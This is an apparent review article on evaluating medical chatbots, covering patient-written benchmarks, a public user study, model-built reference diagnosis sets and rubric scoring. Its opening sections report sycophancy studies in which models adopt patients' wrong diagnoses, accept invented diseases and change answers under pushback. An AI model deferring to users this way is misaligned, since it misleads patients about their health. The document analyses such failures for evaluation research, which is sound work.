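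On average, the models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief was a plausible alternative. For plausible alternatives, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. These two models are behind the free versions of popular chatbots. Gemma-3-27B accepted invented diseases half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

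When patients suggested a plausible alternative diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, mostly to one the patient had not suggested. It also changed its leading diagnosis more often for a control patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease than for most of the patients who named one. So some of the apparent deference to patients' beliefs is a reaction to disagreement.

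The experiment shows that pushback changes diagnoses, but not why. The usual explanation is that people who rate answers during training prefer agreement, so models learn to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation overstates the user's role. They added a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and varied who endorsed it. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, much more often than either. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, or that only a private grader would, also made little difference.

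One explanation is that a model treats the user's guess as evidence and gives it too much weight. Shapira and colleagues tested this idea in open models by removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. The full mechanism is still unknown. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reviews studies that trace the behaviour to certain layers or components without establishing how those parts produce it.

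The overlap makes sycophancy hard to train away, because a model that learns to ignore "I think it's just heartburn" might also ignore "my cardiologist says I have angina". In another of their tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so some of Sonnet's changes were improvements.

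### Clues to sex, race or status

A message can reveal something about its writer without stating it, and a model might use that information. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of information inside three open models in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read a short text that indicated a patient's sex or race, then copied that activity into the model while it worked on another text. Changing a single layer could switch the sex of the patient in the case descriptions a model wrote. Information about race was spread more widely and harder to change.

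The researchers then replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient" in hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety. They asked one of the models, OLMo-7B-Instruct, whether each patient was at risk of depression. With the internal signal for "female", it answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often than with the signal for "male". In a similar test of race, it answered yes about 8 points more often for "Black" than for "white". The size of both differences depended on how the instruction was phrased.

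This is causal evidence that a model's internal record of sex or race can alter a medical prediction, but the researchers inserted the signal themselves. They cite earlier work in which models could identify a patient's race from clinical notes after explicit mentions were removed, but it is still conjecture that an ordinary patient's writing style changes the advice in this way. Not every difference is an error, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

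### What came earlier in the conversation

In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies, which stay in the prompt, affect its next answer. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 how strongly to prioritise each of two patients for treatment. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for patient A and 82.5% for patient B, and the benefit would be the same if it worked. They then repeated the question with one extra sentence, for example that patient B came from a lower-income background. In one version the prompt included the model's first answer, and in the other it was left out.

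Showing a model its earlier answer made a statistically significant difference in 16 of 32 comparisons (four models and eight personal attributes), compared with the one or two expected by chance. In 11 of the 16, it led to a larger shift towards B, the patient with the slightly worse prospects. Four of the five shifts in the opposite direction came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, as if its first answer had anchored it.

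Because the researchers controlled what each model saw, the effect of the earlier answer is causal, but their explanation for it is conjecture. They suggest that repeating a question with one new fact leads a model to treat that fact as relevant. Two results fit this explanation. Repeating the scenario unchanged, or adding a sentence saying there was no new clinical information, caused no significant drift. When the extra sentence used morally charged terms such as "disadvantaged", GPT-5-mini switched its preference to B almost every time.

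The extra sentence affected the models less when Gibson and colleagues lowered B's chance of success to 78.75%, and it had no meaningful effect in a further test with a much larger difference between the patients. This suggests that wording matters most when the choice is close on the facts, although the researchers controlled the gap between the patients, not the gap between the model's scores.

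### Errors in the scoring

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from how testers score answers. A common method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options and ignores what the model would write. Another searches the reply for an exact phrase, so it can mark a correct answer wrong when a reworded instruction leads the model to express that answer differently.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the problem. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 versions of the instructions. On one set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 had an accuracy ranging from 25% to 90% under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged whether each reply matched the right answer in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Human annotators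 largely agreed with the model's judgments.

That is strong evidence against taking large swings in older studies at face value. It also casts some doubt on the results of Kostić and colleagues. Their largest drop was on the benchmark scored by exact match, and their smallest, relative to the scale, was on the one graded by a model. Scoring probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because rearranging sentences caused a much smaller drop under the same exact-match scoring.

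Vague instructions may also inflate the figures. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) links some of the variation to prompts that do not make clear what kind of answer the tester wants. When models gave the permitted answers higher scores, their results were better and often varied less from prompt to prompt, though this is a correlation.

However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording the options of English multiple-choice questions turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right, so most of the changes cancelled out. In Hua and colleagues' human check, 73% of questions were answered either correctly under all 12 versions of the instructions or incorrectly under all 12. The other 27% were answered correctly under some versions and incorrectly under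 others, and on a set of especially hard science questions that share was 48%. Better scoring therefore removes much, but not all, of the apparent sensitivity. The 12 versions also changed only the instructions around each question, so these results are weak evidence of how models respond when patients describe the same symptoms in their own words.

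## Authentic questions and real users

The context criterion calls for test questions that represent real use. Testers can take questions from medical exams or archives of patients' messages to doctors, have a language model play the patient, or recruit people to consult a chatbot. Exam questions are the easiest to use but the least like what patients write.

### Exam questions

One exam question that Li and colleagues put to GPT-4.1-mini describes a 66-year-old man who has felt tired for three months. It lists his medicines, pulse, temperature and oxygen level, an enlarged spleen, tiny red spots on his arms and legs, and three blood counts. It ends with a blood smear whose immature cells contain needle-shaped inclusions, a strong sign of acute myelogenous leukaemia, the expected answer. A man with this disease who consulted a chatbot at home would have no blood smear to report. He would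 probably mention the tiredness, but he might not think the spots were related.

*Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies medical tests by how much background they supply and how open the question is. Most current tests combine precise background with multiple-choice questions, whose options also make the right answer easier to find. The cases come from textbooks and journal articles, so most irrelevant details have already been removed. At a first appointment, a doctor has incomplete information and must decide what to ask. In the studies the paper reviews, models did significantly worse on the same material when they started with incomplete information. Arya Rao, who led a study of chatbots at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* that models name the final diagnosis well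 once the data are complete, but "they struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

Exams come with an answer key, and anyone can rerun them on a new model. They are a good way to check whether a model has medical knowledge, which is hardly in doubt for current models. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that four models scored between 92% and 99% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, and between 63% and 77% on the harder MedXpertQA. But a model that scores 99% on an exam may still give bad advice to a patient who leaves out half of the case, because the exam doesn't include incomplete cases.

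### From 100,000 consultations to 2,697 questions

Li and colleagues wanted questions written by patients. Their test set, HealthCareMagic-Diagnosis (HCM-Dx), was originally training data for another project, *ChatDoctor*. For that project, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted a Meta model to medicine using about 100,000 patient-doctor exchanges from the consultation website HealthCareMagic. They chose real exchanges because patients describe symptoms casually, and they expected invented dialogues to be too specific and too similar to one another.

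The ChatDoctor team then removed very short conversations automatically and checked the doctors' replies for errors by hand. They erased details that identified the patient or the doctor, corrected the grammar with a program called LanguageTool, and released the cleaned conversations to the public.

Li and colleagues used a model to judge whether each patient's message in the first 20,000 exchanges explicitly asked for a diagnosis or a cause, for example by writing "what could this be". Messages that asked about both treatment and cause counted, but those that asked only how to treat a problem or whether it was serious did not. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and they instructed it to answer "no" when in doubt. They kept only the messages that received a "yes" with the highest confidence, which left 2,697, or about 13%. They reserved the other 80,000 exchanges for later validation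 and extensions.

Unlike exam questions, these messages came from people who wanted an answer for themselves or someone close to them, and many are vague or mix several requests. However, filtering and correcting the messages removed some of the variation that a study of wording needs. Correcting the grammar took out errors that tired or sick people make, so a tester who wants to study those errors has to put them back. Dropping the shortest conversations probably removed some of the queries with the least detail. Searching for explicit requests excluded patients who asked only whether they should go to hospital, although many people ask chatbots for help with that kind of decision.

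The archive also has no messages from people who lacked internet access, could not write in the site's language, or had symptoms so alarming that they called an ambulance instead. Those who did write expected a doctor to read the message. People may write less to a chatbot because it replies at once and they can add more later. Using the first 20,000 exchanges instead of a random sample could skew the set further if the file is in any particular order.

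Logs from AI tools record how people write to a machine. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. Users could choose between a traditional questionnaire and a chatbot. The logs include each user's age, sex and symptoms, the urgency of the advice, and what the user planned to do next. They cover only completed sessions, so anyone who gave up partway is missing.

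Archives also raise a privacy problem that removing names does not fully solve. A neighbour could still recognise someone from the combination of a rare disease, an age and the story of an accident. Patients wrote to HealthCareMagic to get help from a doctor, and anyone can now download their messages.

The ChatDoctor team released the exchanges for training models, so later chatbots may have been trained on them. A model may answer a message unusually well if that message was in its training data. If this advantage is lost when the message is reworded, the rewording will seem to do more harm than it really does. Li and colleagues did not use the doctors' replies as their reference standard, so a model gains less from having memorised a reply, but this does not fully remove the problem.

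Finally, HCM-Dx gives the model a single message from each patient. Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a differential diagnosis may have limited value when the message lacks the necessary facts. They score the diagnoses in the reply, so a model that asked only a sensible question, such as "How quickly did the pain come on?", would get no credit for it.

### HealthBench and its successor

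OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 longer conversations, each with a physician-written rubric, according to *MDIA* (2026). A rubric can reward a useful question or a clear explanation as well as a correct diagnosis. The benchmark is also harder than the standard exams. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared models on 30 medical benchmarks and found HealthBench to be among the hardest of those with open-ended answers. Most of its conversations are with patients, but Li and colleagues point out that they are synthetic. HealthBench's scoring therefore draws on better expert judgement than HCM-Dx's, but its questions are less authentic.

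Its successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), is for clinicians. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations produced by physicians from 50 countries and 26 specialties. In 115 of the tasks, the user sends a second message. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4, running in its ChatGPT for Clinicians service, outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that issues a benchmark also sells the models. Even if the result is accurate, it is little evidence about patients, because physicians know which facts to include. The selection also favours especially informative cases and includes some adversarial ones, so the mix of tasks does not match what clinicians see in practice.

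### An experiment with members of the public

A benchmark can measure the quality of a reply but not what a person does after reading it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised experiment that studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

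The researchers asked participants to imagine that they had the symptoms, and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that can search the internet. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 responses.

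When the models received the full scenarios without a human user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

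| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

### Missing facts, unused advice and wording

The table helps show where the failures occurred. In conversation with participants, the models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants then named one at least 34 points less often than the models had, so the larger loss came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

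Facts missing from participants' messages explain much of the drop in the models' performance. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario told a chatbot about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion, according to *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times article republished by CNA Lifestyle.

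The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model focused on one term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant provided more details.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. That is little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions, probably because participants couldn't tell which were correct, so it would be unfair to blame them for simply ignoring good advice.

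The models' own judgement was the bigger problem in deciding what to do next, the most important choice. Even when given all the facts, they chose the wrong course in 43.7% of cases. Involving a person raised that error rate by at least 12 percentage points.

The evidence on wording is much thinner. Two participants given the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o sent one of them to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean seems to have described this pair to NPR, and he told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences". But in the published transcripts, only the participant sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly.

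The two messages therefore differed in an important fact as well as in wording. Each participant received only one reply, so random sampling may have contributed to the difference between the replies. The pair is good evidence that dangerous advice can follow a message that omits one detail, but it cannot establish that GPT-4o reacted to wording alone.

The experiment therefore does not measure how often wording causes failures. However, its conversations are public, so a tester could estimate this by taking all the opening messages for one scenario, adding whatever facts each lacked, and running every message several times. If the answers varied more between messages than between runs of the same message, the extra variation would come from how people wrote.

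That estimate would still come from people playing a role. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may consult a chatbot differently about their own health. Participants were not in pain and had no reason to be frightened. They also worked from a written description, and some may have copied its wording, so real patients' messages could vary more than theirs did.

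### What exams and simulated patients failed to predict

An experiment with 1,298 people costs far more than running a benchmark. Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted their results. They gave the three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on a condition while participants using that model were right less than 20% of the time. Across scenarios, exam scores had little correlation with how well people did. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since some conditions had very few questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for the haemorrhage.

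The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and consult one of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the results for people.

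The simulated patients were also much too alike, which is a serious flaw in a test of how people differ. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored only two to three points higher for the course of action and no higher for naming a condition. If the simulation had tracked reality, people's scores would also have been about 10 points higher.

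This result concerns one simulated patient, built on a 2024 model with a short set of instructions. A newer model told to forget details, ramble or panic might behave more realistically, but testers would have to check it against real people before relying on it.

Researchers continue to use simulated patients because they are cheap and put no real patients at risk. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses them to test how well models explain care instructions to patients leaving hospital. GPT-5.5 did best, covering about 70% of the required topics, weighted by importance. This figure depends mainly on what the model wrote. The benchmark also scores how much the simulated patient learned, but that score is useful only if the simulated patient learns roughly as much as a tired patient going home would.

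### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version of ChatGPT they tested. A spokesperson told the New York Times that newer models answer health questions significantly better and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Those questions could recover some facts that participants left out. When given the full scenario, the old models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but often recommended the wrong course of action, so better medical knowledge could improve the recommendations more than the naming of conditions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

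No one appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. The nearest equivalent is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an AI agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe, and participants who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared. However, every group used AI, and the study measured ratings and feelings rather than whether people made correct decisions. Studies often don't measure decisions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that research on trust in chatbots for diagnosis relied largely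 on what people said they intended to do.

*More than Decision Support* (2026) avoids role-play by following 25 patients who kept diaries about their own health problems. The researchers recruited them through Chinese social media and online communities. One patient with a perforated eardrum listed 13 medical visits and eight AI services. A diary can record how advice affects a decision over weeks, which a single conversation cannot. But the researchers excluded ten people whose entries were too brief or off topic, so the study, like the ChatDoctor archive, may underrepresent people who write very little.

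Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on newer models in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they tested OpenAI's current chat model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four cases written by physicians. Each case opened with a short, vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and revealed the danger over later messages. In 9 of the 12 case-model pairs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

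Some of those replies also asked questions, and early advice is not always unsafe. But for a patient who was vomiting, none of the three models initially asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which made the vomiting a possible emergency. When another patient opened with "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions. The models seemed more careful when the first message sounded alarming, although the cases also differed in their symptoms. The results suggest that newer models still miss important questions, but four cases with one run per combination are too few to estimate how often.

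A fixed script reveals the insulin at a set point whether or not the model asks about it, so Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues reran two of the cases with a simulated patient that answered only the questions the model asked. For that purpose, the simulation only has to withhold a fact until the model asks for it, which is much easier to check than whether it writes or decides as the public would.

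## Reference standards when several answers are reasonable

Testers need to check more than consistency, because a model can be consistently wrong. To meet the utility criterion, they also need a reference standard that separates useful answers from useless ones.

### Why one correct answer is not enough

An exam case usually contains enough detail to point to one diagnosis. When Li and colleagues used exam questions, they told GPT-4.1-mini not to list several possibilities. A model judge marked the reply wrong if it hedged or named the right diagnosis only as one of several options.

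That rule makes little sense for the message about the tight chest, because angina, asthma, anaemia and acid reflux could all explain the symptom, and nobody could choose between them from a few sentences. If the answer key listed only "angina", a model that guessed "angina" would get full marks, while one that replied "angina or asthma, and you need an examination to find out which" would get none.

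A single reference answer also misleads testers who compare two wordings. Suppose the calm message produces "angina, possibly asthma" and the frightened one produces "asthma, possibly angina". If a reply counts as correct only when it lists angina first, testers record a change from right to wrong, although both patients learn of the same two conditions. Or suppose neither reply lists angina first, but one warns of a possible heart attack and the other does not. Testers score both as wrong and record no change, although the difference could decide whether the patient seeks help.

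### Three sets of diagnoses

Li and colleagues replaced the single answer with three sets of diagnoses for each patient's message, which they built as follows:

1. GPT-4.1-mini extracts the facts from the message and drops everything else.
2. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each read the extracted facts, without the original message, and propose diagnoses for each set.
3. A diagnosis enters a set if at least two of the three models put it there.

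The plausible set contains every diagnosis that the facts reasonably suggest, up to ten per model. The highly likely set contains the leading explanations, usually one to three. The safety-critical set contains plausible conditions so dangerous or urgent that a clinician would want to rule them out or warn the patient about them. The last two sets are subsets of the plausible set and can overlap.

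One message was about a 15-year-old boy who weighed 28 kg and had lost his appetite. Tests had found hepatitis B and C, fluid in the abdomen and growths in both lobes of the liver. Gemini 3 Pro proposed seven plausible diagnoses. It put liver cancer and end-stage liver disease in the highly likely set, and only liver cancer in the safety-critical set.

To score a reply, a model extracts the list of diagnoses *D* that it contains. If *P*, *H* and *S* are the plausible, highly likely and safety-critical sets, the scores are

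$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{|\{d \in D : d \text{ matches an entry in } P\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{coverage of likely diagnoses} = \frac{|\{h \in H : h \text{ matches an entry in } D\}|}{|H|}$$

$$\text{coverage of safety-critical diagnoses} = \frac{|\{s \in S : s \text{ matches an entry in } D\}|}{|S|}$$

$$\text{breadth} = |D|$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of". Plausibility is the share of the reply's diagnoses that are reasonable, and the coverage scores are the shares of the reference diagnoses that the reply mentions. A model judge decides which diagnoses match, and it accepts synonyms and specific forms of a disease in place of the general one.

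As an invented example, suppose the models had agreed on three sets of diagnoses for the tight chest. The plausible set contains angina, asthma, anaemia, acid reflux, heart attack and a blood clot in the lung. Of these, angina and asthma are highly likely, and the heart attack and the clot are safety-critical. A reply lists asthma, acid reflux, anaemia and shingles. Three of its four diagnoses are plausible, so its plausibility is 75%. It covers one of the two highly likely diagnoses (50%) and neither of the two safety-critical ones (0%), and its breadth is 4. Averaging the three percentages would give 42%, which would hide that the reply mentioned neither emergency.

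### How two clinicians edited the sets

Li and colleagues asked two clinicians to edit the sets for 50 questions independently, removing wrong diagnoses and adding missing ones.

| Set | Both clinicians removed something | Both added something | At least one removed something | At least one added something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 8% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Plausible | 6% | 18% | 46% | 66% |
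| Safety-critical | 2% | 20% | 16% | 56% |

The models rarely included a diagnosis that both clinicians rejected. They more often omitted conditions, especially dangerous ones. Both clinicians thought a safety-critical diagnosis was missing in 20% of questions, and at least one thought so in 56%. With only 50 questions, these figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 11% to 33% and 42% to 69%, respectively.

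The clinicians also seldom agreed on what was missing. Both added a safety-critical diagnosis in ten of the 50 questions, but they added the same one only once. The 20% is therefore the share of questions where both found the set incomplete, whether or not they agreed on the correction. Editing a finished list may also have made them less likely to notice gaps than if they had written their own lists, as the independent panel of doctors did in the Oxford-led experiment with members of the public.

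Li and colleagues conclude that the check broadly supports their sets, and they attribute much of the disagreement to messages that lack the facts a doctor needs. Data from OpenAI's HealthBench fit that explanation. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases where they judged whether a reply met a criterion. In a subset that other physicians had labelled, the disagreement rate was 28.0% where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. However, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so missing information is only part of the explanation.

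Testers can also compare an AI with each expert separately instead of merging the experts' answers into one standard. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) measures how well an AI's list of diagnoses agrees with each expert's list, then divides by how well the experts agree with one another. The most lenient version divides the AI's best match with any expert by the worst match between two experts. If those matches are 60% and 40%, the score is 1.5. One eccentric expert makes it easier to score above 1, so the full formula can also include averages over all the experts.

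An incomplete standard does less damage to a study of wording than to a ranking of models. Testers score the replies to both wordings against the same sets, so many errors affect both scores equally and cancel out in the comparison. Errors remain when the wording changes whether a model mentions a condition missing from the sets. For example, if a model mentions a dangerous condition only in reply to the calm message, and the set wrongly omits that condition, the test gives no credit for the warning and may even count it as implausible.

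### Doctors' scores and the length of the list

Li and colleagues also scored the physicians who had answered the patients on the consultation website. Of the diagnoses these physicians named, 83.4% were plausible, about the same as for the models. But the physicians covered only 41.3% of the highly likely diagnoses and 16.7% of the safety-critical ones, while every model covered at least 64% and 27%, respectively. The physicians named 2.18 diagnoses on average, and the models between 4.5 and 7.5.

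The scoring favours long lists. Adding a diagnosis cannot lower coverage, and it lowers plausibility only if the diagnosis is outside the plausible set. In the invented chest case, adding angina, heart attack and a clot to the reply would raise plausibility from 75% to 86% and both coverage scores to 100%. A reply that listed the whole plausible set would score 100% on all three measures. Only breadth would show how long the list was, so it has to appear beside the other scores.

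Per diagnosis named, the physicians covered about 19% of the likely set, compared with 10–15% for the models. This comparison favors short lists, since the first entries should be the most probable, but it suggests that the physicians chose carefully.

A longer list can also be harder to use, and participants in the Oxford-led experiment struggled to pick out the correct conditions even from short lists. Li and colleagues tried telling GPT-4.1-mini to consider dangerous possibilities, using messages rewritten in a neutral clinical style. Its safety-critical coverage rose, but its average list grew from 3.76 to 8.42 diagnoses. The researchers judged such long lists much less useful and kept their instructions minimal.

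Doctors can score poorly even when other doctors write and apply the standard. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria. Physicians wrote replies to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians judged that the replies met only 34% of the criteria. A checklist credits what a reply states, but a doctor may leave out what she considers obvious or unlikely. Doctors' scores also depend on their working conditions. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses real online consultations and treats its physicians' scores as an "operational baseline". Its researchers also collected a second set of replies from physicians with ample time and reference materials.

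The website's doctors were answering patients, and nobody had asked them for a full differential diagnosis. Li and colleagues interpret the doctors' short lists as prioritisation. That is probably right in many cases, but the scores cannot show whether a doctor considered a heart attack and dismissed it or never thought of it.

### Models that set the standard for related models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed the models that built the reference sets, as well as four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested. If the larger models used to build the reference sets omit a dangerous condition, the reference sets will not include it, and the scoring will not penalize a smaller model from the same company for omitting it too.

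Requiring two votes out of three helps less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two replies. The correlation between judges was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge. HCM-Dx used a different task and different models, so 1.4 is only a rough guide to how much evidence the agreement of its three models provides.

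Larger panels can have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

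It is less clear how much a model gains when another model from the same developer helps set the standard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. In the HCM-Dx results, no DeepSeek model helped build the sets, yet the DeepSeek model's coverage was close to that of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash and no lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Any advantage from sharing a developer therefore seems small, though this comparison cannot detect omissions that models from all four companies share.

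The way the sets are built could also affect a comparison of wordings, because the three models that set the standard receive a list of facts without the patient's tone or asides. If a tester rewrites a message in a similarly bare style, the tested model receives almost the same input, and its diagnoses may match theirs more closely for that reason alone.

Li and colleagues defend their design as a way to keep testing practical. Five models that each answer 2,697 messages five times produce 67,425 replies. A physician who spent a minute on each would need more than 1,100 hours, and testing a second wording would double that. This workload is a strong reason to let models match diagnoses, but a weaker reason to let them write the standard, because each message needs its sets written only once. At ten minutes per message, writing them would take about 450 hours. That is a lot for a university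 group, but 141 physicians helped construct the cases for ClinConsensus. Alternatively, physicians could write the sets from scratch for a few hundred messages, and the testers could then check whether their conclusions about wording still held.

### Rubrics from physicians and guidelines

Each criterion in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics describes something specific, such as sending the patient to urgent care when necessary, and carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A grader decides whether the reply meets it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content that a reply should avoid.

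HCM-Dx has no such negative criteria, so a reply could mention a heart attack, tell the patient to wait a week, and still get credit for covering that condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out the quality of explanations, and that the urgency of care may sometimes be a better target than a diagnosis.

One problem with rubrics is that a reply can earn points for generic content. In ClinConsensus, 11 models met 60.2% of general criteria, such as including suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those specific to the case. Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, roughly the physicians' average. A reply that meets 10 scores 1/21, or about 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 11/21, or about 52%. Under this rule, GPT-5.2's score fell from 52.1% to 32.9%. The rule still counts every criterion equally, so a reply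 loses no more for missing an emergency than for leaving out a courtesy.

In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that physicians choose and weight criteria by hand without a clear rationale, so standards may differ from question to question. They built an AI agent that writes rubrics from a lung cancer guideline and the research behind it, and records a source for each element. The agent sorts good content into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have elements. It also lists errors at three levels of severity, from slips that leave the recommendation safe to dangerous advice, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take. A separate check deducts a little for irrelevant text, which discourages padding.

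A reply's score is the credit it earns minus its penalties, divided by the maximum credit, with a floor of zero:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i - \sum_j \lambda_j g_j}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

The weight of a desired element is *w*, and *h* is 1 if the reply contains it. The penalty for an error is λ, and *g* is 1 if the reply makes that error. Suppose a question has two elements of each kind, with invented weights of 3, 2 and 1 points, for a maximum of 12. A reply with both must-haves and one should-have earns 8 points. If it also recommends an inferior treatment, with a 2-point penalty, it scores 6/12, or 50%. A single critical error sets the score to zero, however complete the rest of the reply is.

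Basing the rubric on a guideline makes it less circular, because a reader can trace each element to a published source. Three model judges then vote on each element. Their verdicts matched the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). However, the published test has only 92 questions about one disease, and many patients who write to a chatbot have no diagnosis yet. Guidelines also exist for symptoms such as chest pain, so testers could use them to decide which dangerous conditions belong in a safety-critical set, instead of having models vote.

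### How far to trust a model judge

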